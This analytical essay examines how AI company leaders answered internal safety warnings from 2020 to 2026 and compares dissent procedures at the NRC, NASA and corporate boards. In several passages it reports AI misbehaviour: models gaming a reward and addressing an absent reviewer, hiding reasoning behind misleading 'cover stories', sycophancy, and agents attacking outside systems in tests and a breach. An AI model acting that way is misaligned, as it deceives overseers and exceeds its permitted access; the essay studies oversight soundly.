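In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the dangers of ever larger language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, argued that training such models used a great deal of energy, that the models absorbed prejudice from training text too vast for anyone to check, and that readers would mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using a language model to interpret search queries.

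That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She responded with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In early December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

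Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff. He wrote that the team had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Authors can usually fix such omissions by adding a few paragraphs. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its rules on confidential files.

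Google's leaders tried to keep their own experts' names off the paper, a public warning about a technology the company was developing, and the expert who resisted lost her job. Other researchers at Google could reasonably conclude that a similar paper would put their jobs at risk. The leaders did not simply ignore the paper, since Dean disputed what it said, and the paper did not include a request to stop a particular project.

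### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI, and announced a team to find one within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale. This would take a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

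Ten months later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that share. Its quarterly budget was far smaller, and leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

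Nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and so owed 20. It could deliver five units a year or, as one of Kahn's sources suggested, one or two a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. On the most generous reading, then, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team with three years left. In its announcement, OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem, not only to this team, and said it expected others to contribute. But researchers can't plan experiments around a promise that allows the company to give them almost nothing for three years.

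According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of the New Yorker's investigation, Leike had complained to the board in writing that the company put its product and income first. He resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Goldman (2024) quotes his parting appeal to OpenAI's staff to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing".

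OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said they would put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling later ones. Holmes saw a case for moving the Superalignment team's members into the wider research division in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Neither argument quite explains why OpenAI refused the team's requests for chips, because the team had also intended to learn from existing models and needed chips to do that.

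Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. This left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, could not get the company to deliver what it had publicly promised. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who left after Leike and Sutskever, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

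### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the week that Leike resigned. It was the company's first big chance to use its new procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Testers did the work in one week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a launch date the leaders had chosen. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people told The Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted, that safety staff had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

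A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the schedule had been "squeezed". In April he had warned Murati and other leaders that time would be tight, and they had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined. The team rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some features for further safety work.

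The fallback was a sensible precaution. If the tests went badly, OpenAI could still launch the new model without some of its features, so leaders had less reason to explain a bad result away. But the fallback could help only if a week was long enough to find a problem and think about it, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group's time would be limited too. The Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed. Employees expected the model to pass, however, so this case is a poor test of whether leaders would have stopped. OpenAI promised more time in future, and the team member said that afterwards, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

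### The update that users preferred

A year later OpenAI released an update that made the same model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it three days later, according to FXStreet (2025).

OpenAI wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the pre-release checks did not include a test for it. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's description of having to choose between holding the update back because of the testers' comments and trusting the favourable results. OpenAI released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

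The New York Times heard of a clearer warning in interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder, the version known inside OpenAI as "HH" won the user tests because people came back to it more often, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times as saying that OpenAI overruled this team because of the user tests. The two accounts may describe different groups of staff. If the Times is right, though, the decision-makers were warned of a specific fault rather than a vague unease.

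Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and user tests overrule testers' impressions. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 updates make a model harmfully flattering, and that users prefer 90 of those 100 and 720 of the 900 sound ones. Among the updates users prefer, 11 per cent are flattering, compared with 10 per cent of all updates. Because people like being flattered, their preference for an update is no reassurance that it isn't flattering. Now suppose testers complain about half the flattering updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If users prefer an update but testers complain about it, the chance that it is flattering is 38 per cent, so even a vague complaint from testers would be much better evidence than users' approval.

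OpenAI's leaders had received another hint. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Altman and others received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. The emails read like praise, so calling them warnings would be harsh. But they arrived before the April update, which suggests that withdrawing the update did not remove the whole problem. The company defends its attention to returning users. In the Khaleej Times article of the same title, a spokeswoman says that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

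### An engineer at Microsoft

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. Jones kept testing, found that Copilot Designer would produce violent and sexual images, and asked Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. In March 2024 he published letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and kept the product on the market. After CNBC reported on the images, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that produced them.

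Microsoft also released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, according to the unsigned summary of the New Yorker's investigation. Nobody has reported that an employee warned Microsoft's leaders about this, so it doesn't show that they rejected a warning.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's leaders behaved differently in the summer of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI barred its most capable models from any task in its research clusters where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run. The company said meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI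 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Astra had played no part in the breach, but on August 7 OpenAI announced that it was slowing the model's development because it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

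OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the breach. Researchers gave models the hardest hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, though a model that recognised the targets as part of a test would also have left them alone.

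OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. Nolan reports that the company told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra that same day. This may well be the restarted run, but OpenAI has not said so. It released Astra on September 3, six days after the restart. Its leaders evidently thought that the new controls had dealt with the danger, or at least that waiting longer would not reduce it enough to justify the delay.

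The new controls included the kind of monitoring that the two employees had complained was missing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company had the resources to do this all along, but it would have slowed its research.

### Anthropic's freeze, pause and delay

Anthropic's leaders acted on some internal warnings before anyone outside the company had noticed a problem. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, staff saw a model called Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

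By spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some training had accidentally rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its private reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its thinking. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. Reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty, and Anthropic reinstated those only after repairing them. The same month, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

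These measures did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had largely overlooked evaluations in its security effort, especially those that outside firms ran. Some human reviewers had also dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic later admitted that it had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

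After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had publicly argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore differed less that August than it had appeared. Mills and Sabin observed that "neither is stopping", and most of the paused training had resumed by the end of the month.

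The delay Amodei announced on November 30 went further, because it postponed the start of pretraining for a new generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

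Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, and the price rose about 8 per cent in early trading afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence that shareholders do not punish every delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed Amodei's essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

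### Did the employees' letter cause the pauses?

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. One of them, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked the companies to slow down "proactively" next time.

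The letter is unlikely to have been the main cause of the pauses. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after discovering the breach, and by July 30 Altman was already saying that the breach had forced a pause in training. The signatories also asked the US government to help create a way of slowing the whole industry, rather than asking their own employers to stop alone. Amodei, Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki all signed the letter, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their leaders. It may have made the pauses easier to announce, because leaders knew that many of their employees would approve.

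Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than slowdowns that each company chose for itself. He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### What employees told Axios in November

Employees at the companies remained worried after the pauses. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story"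 for the people checking it. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good point because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic also said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining.

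The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at companies this large. Mills shows that staff are worried but not what their leaders did about it, because she does not describe any leader refusing a specific warning. Her report also conflicts with what Samuel Marks said in September, that senior people at Anthropic worry more than junior ones. Both could be true if executives worry a great deal about superintelligence in general but know less than their researchers about how the newest models behave. Anthropic had decided on its delay before the article appeared, so the article cannot have caused it.

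### Why some warnings led to action

The table below includes the cases where leaders resisted and those where they slowed down. The ratings of cost are rough.

| Case | Who gave the warning | What leaders did | Harm visible by then? | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's language-model paper, 2020 | Co-leader of the ethics team | Told her to withdraw it or remove Google's names | No | Low |
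| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Chief scientist and head of alignment | Refused requests for chips | No | High and lasting |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Testing staff | Kept the launch date, with a fallback | No | A later launch |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | An engineering manager | Kept it on sale, later blocked some prompts | Mostly in tests | High to withdraw, low to block prompts |
| GPT-4o update, before release | Expert testers | Released it | Not clearly | Low |
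| GPT-4o update, after release | Users | Withdrew it in three days | Yes | Low |
| OpenAI's unmonitored tests, before July 2026 | Two employees | Kept to the schedule | No | Slower tests |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Staff investigating the breach | Paused training and added monitoring | Yes | High |
| Astra, August 2026 | Staff testing the model | Slowed its development and release | Not from Astra | High |
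| Anthropic, February–April 2026 | Training and security staff | Discarded training, froze changes | No | Moderate |
| Anthropic, July–August 2026 | Its own staff and a UK agency | Paused risky training | Yes | Moderate |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Nobody named | Delayed pretraining | No new incident | High |

Visible harm is the explanation that best fits when leaders acted. They acted every time the harm was clear, and in most other cases they did not. The strongest evidence comes from two pairs of table rows, each comparing how OpenAI handled the same fault before and after the harm became visible. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days of users complaining. It also put its schedule ahead of monitoring, then made monitoring compulsory after its agents had attacked another company.

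A defender of the leaders could reply that harm is also stronger evidence of danger than a warning. Before the breach, a careful executive might have put the chance of a serious accident at 1 per cent. Afterwards, nobody could doubt that one was possible. Acting only then would be consistent with the rule for pauses if the original estimate was reasonable. This defence is weaker where leaders didn't try to find out how serious the risk was. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's executives investigated the employees' complaint about monitoring, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without first testing it for sycophancy.

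The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of harm, because accidents that hurt other people usually become public. Publicity without an accident mostly led to concessions that were easy to make. Google apologised but did not let Gebru return. Microsoft blocked some prompts. After the reports about Superalignment, OpenAI changed the exit agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising it, but it did not bring the team back. However, OpenAI stopped its hacking tests on July 20, 2026, before it had told the public that its agents were responsible, so it did not need publicity to take that step.

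How much leaders would have to give up does not explain much either. OpenAI refused to delay the GPT-4o update briefly, which would have been a small sacrifice, yet the pauses of 2026 went ahead even though they were expensive. The length of the sacrifice may matter more. Superalignment needed a large share of the company's chips for four years, while the pauses lasted weeks and left the company's plans otherwise intact.

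For the people who saw the danger, being able to act without persuading anyone seems to have mattered more than rank. Rank did not protect Sutskever's team, and Gebru and Leike were senior too. Anthropic's security team had the authority to put its work ahead of other projects in April 2026. For Astra, OpenAI had decided in advance what a "Critical" result would require, so its testers did not have to argue their case from scratch, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch. Astra is only one case, though, and it came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach, when its leaders had strong reason to be cautious.

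Anthropic's actions in February and April are the best evidence that leaders can respond to warnings without an accident prompting them, but the account of those actions is Anthropic's own. Companies choose which of their good decisions to publish, while most of the refusals became public because somebody resigned or spoke to a reporter. If Anthropic's leaders rejected other warnings that spring, outsiders may not have heard about it yet.

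## Changes inside a company that make leaders notice and answer

Leaders of AI companies have mostly acted only after harm was visible. To make them act sooner, a company can change how it looks for overlooked considerations, how it answers scientists who object, and who has the power to stop a project. Other organisations have tried many such measures, and a good test of each is whether it has ever changed a decision that leaders wanted to take. This test slightly underrates them, because leaders who expect scrutiny may drop the worst parts of a plan beforehand.

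### Imagining that the project has failed

A pre-mortem is an exercise for finding flaws in a plan before carrying it out. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The team imagines that the project has failed badly. Each member writes down possible reasons alone, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has heard them all.

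In a pre-mortem, people write down their reasons before they talk, so a fact that only one of them knows is more likely to come up than it was in the hidden-profile experiments. Giving a reason doesn't seem disloyal, because the leader has asked for one. If Plover's makers had held a pre-mortem, somebody might have written that the system behaved well only because they were testing it. But the exercise doesn't help if nobody in the room is able to think of the problem.

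The evidence for pre-mortems is thin. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, using either a pre-mortem or another method, such as listing the plan's pros and cons. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most, which is an improvement if they were overconfident. Neither study followed a real organisation to see whether its leaders changed course.

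Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies hold a pre-mortem before releasing a model, and set out a plausible chain of decisions that could end in failure. They think this would force a company to state how much risk it is willing to accept. A pre-mortem takes an afternoon, so a company needs little evidence to justify one. But it is a poor substitute for a safeguard, because a leader can listen to every reason the release might fail and go ahead anyway.

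### A team whose job was to ask

A company can also pay people to look for missing considerations all year. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led this work, resigned in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, the leaders accepted his team's main conclusion and kept building AGI anyway. They may have expected to be ready in time, which Brundage treated as a separate question.

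There is no public example of the team reversing a decision, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, because advisers often change plans in private. Still, its position was weak, since OpenAI's leaders could close it whenever they liked, as they had closed the Superalignment team five months earlier.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Leaders who worry that everyone agrees with them sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published experiments comparing such advocates with people who really disagreed. In one experiment, some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view. Other groups had a devil's advocate and either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that it matched the view the advocate was arguing for, or knew that it was the opposite.

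Sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. Even an advocate who believed the argument did worse, apparently because the others knew the role had been assigned. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their existing views. Nemeth attributes the difference to the risk a real dissenter takes by speaking up, which makes others wonder whether the objection has merit.

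These experiments measured what participants thought of, not whether executives with money at stake would cancel a launch. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. An appointed critic is therefore probably better than none, but worse than an employee who sincerely disagrees. AI companies have plenty of sincere dissenters, including the employees who signed the letter of July 2026, and could invite some of them to the meeting where leaders decide on a release.

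### How the US nuclear regulator answers a dissenter

A dissenter in the meeting still needs somebody who is obliged to answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, lets its employees file a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO, against a position the agency has already taken. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps, with time limits in business days:

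1. The employee normally talks to managers before filing. The form must describe the agency's position, the objection, its importance for safety, the likely consequences of ignoring it, and an alternative. A manager can file it on behalf of someone who wants to stay unnamed.
2. A programme manager has 10 days to accept or reject the form, and must explain a rejection. There are another 10 days for an informal settlement.
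3. The agency sets up a panel within 10 days, usually with three members. One comes from the employee's own list, if there is one. The employee's supervisor cannot chair it, and people who helped form the disputed position should not sit on it if others are available.
4. The panel writes a short summary of the dispute, agrees it with the employee, and reports within 75 days. It should not consider the employee's motives or qualifications.
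5. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document, decides within 30 days. The panel's advice is not binding. The manager must write to the employee with the decision, the reasons and any follow-up.
6. The employee has 15 days to appeal to the agency's top staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners themselves if the office reports to them. The aim is to decide the appeal within 77 days, and there is no further appeal.

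This procedure would have helped with two of Plover's failures. The head of research would have had to explain in writing why the test score was still good evidence, rather than just adding the scientist's letter to the list for the next version. If the chief executive had misread the letter, the scientist would have noticed when the panel showed her its summary of the dispute.

However, Plover would have been on sale for months by then. A DPO can take 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and an appeal brings the total to about 45 weeks. These are goals that the agency can extend. The original decision normally stands in the meantime, although senior officials can act at once if there seems to be an immediate danger.

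Reviewing a staff objection can take too long to affect the decision it challenges. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions (DPOs) against the approval. Under the 2023 timetable for DPOs, the review panel's report alone could take 75 business days, or about 105 calendar days. The 62 days would end before the panel finished, so the objection could hardly change this decision, though it might improve the agency's reasoning next time.

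The NRC has a separate non-concurrence process for objections to a document that is still a draft. An AI company deciding whether to release a model would do better to copy that one, because leaders receive the objection while they can still change their minds.

### What reviews of the NRC's procedure found

Few people use the differing professional opinion (DPO) process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs in about ten years and had issued decisions on 24, but these counts do not show how often the dissenter won. The agency judged the process sound and said that most staff would be willing to use it.

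*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a later review for the agency, collected more than 400 concerns about the DPO and non-concurrence processes. The NRC's records confirmed the complaints about delay but contained no data for checking the rest. Interviewees largely agreed that the agency would keep both processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to express a differing view and get a response. That aim is respectable, but a company could fully achieve it without stopping any dangerous product from launching.

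Harrison also pointed out that a sound objection improves a decision only if the person who holds it files it and the process then reaches the right answer. If 60 per cent of such people file, and the process gets 70 per cent of their cases right, only 42 per cent of sound objections succeed. Even a perfect panel could not raise that figure above 60 per cent unless more people filed.

Fear is one reason to stay silent. In a 2015 survey of staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of someone getting a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) takes these figures from an internal NRC study, which also found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three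 years. In a survey of people who had filed formal dissents, known as differing professional opinions (DPOs), every respondent for 2016 reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent.

The study, which the agency released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may keep employees from speaking up, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, answered that the NRC defines a "chilled" workplace by what employees believe will happen to them, and that by its own figures the agency met that definition. He seems right. Whether reprisal is real matters a great deal to an accused manager, but an employee who wrongly expects to be punished still keeps quiet. Congress later required the NRC to report on what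 it had done in response to the study.

More recent reforms have focused on speed. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop and interviews with former NRC staff, who wanted to keep the DPO process but make it faster and spend less effort on minor issues. Most had been senior, including five former commissioners and four former executive directors, and only one was listed as an engineer, so they had more experience receiving dissent than filing it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which held the workshop, also wants the agency to license reactors faster.

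In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO), a formal objection by staff, from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director, said that staff use the program's two processes about ten times a year or less, and that many of the issues are "not all that safety significant".

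An answer that takes three weeks is more likely to arrive in time to change a decision than one that takes six months. But when managers screen objections, they may give a low rank and the least attention to those whose importance they do not understand, which are the ones that most need a careful panel. In an early trial of the new approach, the NRC finished two non-concurrence cases in an average of 7.5 business days, but this does not show whether it decided them well.

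### NASA's route to the top

NASA rewrote its rules on dissent after the loss of Columbia. People who disagree with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. They take this document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The manager who decides must record the decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal level by level up to the NASA Administrator.

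NASA tries to settle a dissent before acting on the decision, rather than within a fixed number of days. A programme manager can go ahead in the meantime, but must tell more senior officials that the programme is proceeding at risk. Engineering and safety staff also have a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for the schedule. Harrison adds that NASA accepted anonymous dissents and had an ombudsman, but measured how well these arrangements worked only through staff survey questions.

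In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted some risk to the shuttle but argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the launch damaged it. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. That does not prove Griffin right, but he had heard the objection and answered it, whereas NASA's top officials had no chance to do so the night before the Challenger launch.

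In February 2009 NASA postponed another Discovery launch several times because engineers did not yet understand why a valve had cracked on the previous shuttle flight. They could not prove that the valve was dangerous, but this time managers treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Discovery flew in March. Dissent clearly changed a decision that leaders wanted to take, although it did so in the ordinary launch reviews and not through a formal appeal. The procedure may have mattered less than the managers' readiness for such objections, which they had learned to expect after losing two crews.

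### What AI companies promise their employees

In 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Employees can use an anonymous hotline, and the policy forbids retaliation. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Since 2024, Anthropic has promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that staff can anonymously report possible breaches of that policy and that it will protect them from retaliation. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct with channels for reporting misconduct. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers.

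Most of these channels suit an employee who has seen somebody break a rule. But Plover's scientist, whose company had followed its procedure exactly, complained that the procedure measured the wrong thing. None of the published policies gives someone in her position what the NRC gives its staff: a panel from outside the chain of command, a written answer with reasons, and an appeal.

The two OpenAI employees in 2026 also had a way to raise their objection, and top executives replied, though reportedly only about the schedule. A rule requiring executives to answer the objection itself might have helped more than another hotline. Barkett and colleagues recommend such a rule, under which companies would record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it up a line of management that is not under pressure to release the product.

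If the NRC can meet its new target of 11 to 21 business days, executives will have a weaker case for saying that a company releasing a model every few months has no time for panels. The companies have not published how many concerns their channels receive or how many decisions changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the channels pass the test.

### The board that dismissed Altman

An appeal inside a company eventually reaches the board, which can overrule the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman. OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit, and its directors had a legal duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

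Toner gave examples in an interview the following May. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that on several occasions he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

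OpenAI's next board took a different view. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account can be consistent with this, because directors who believe a chief executive is misleading them cannot tell whether the products are safe, even if safety concerns did not prompt them to act.

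The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the directors had explained very little to them. Altman came back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept a seat.

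The board therefore changed a decision that a leader wanted to take, but could not make the change last. It had the legal authority it needed but lacked the support of staff and investors, without whom the company would not have survived for long. Better information would also have helped, because a board that relies on the chief executive to report safety problems will struggle to convince anyone that he is hiding them.

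A board might still be able to stop a dangerous model. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a two-month delay, especially if they were worried too. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. Nobody has reported that the committee has used this power against the executives' wishes.

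### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some control of the company to people who don't profit from it. According to the company's 2023 description, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors at first and a majority of the board over time.

OpenAI's old board chose its own members and controlled the company directly. At Anthropic, the trustees choose directors, and the directors oversee the chief executive. The trustees can therefore replace a board majority that has become too close to management without winning a vote among the directors. But they are one step further from the company's decisions, and cannot themselves order it to stop training a model.

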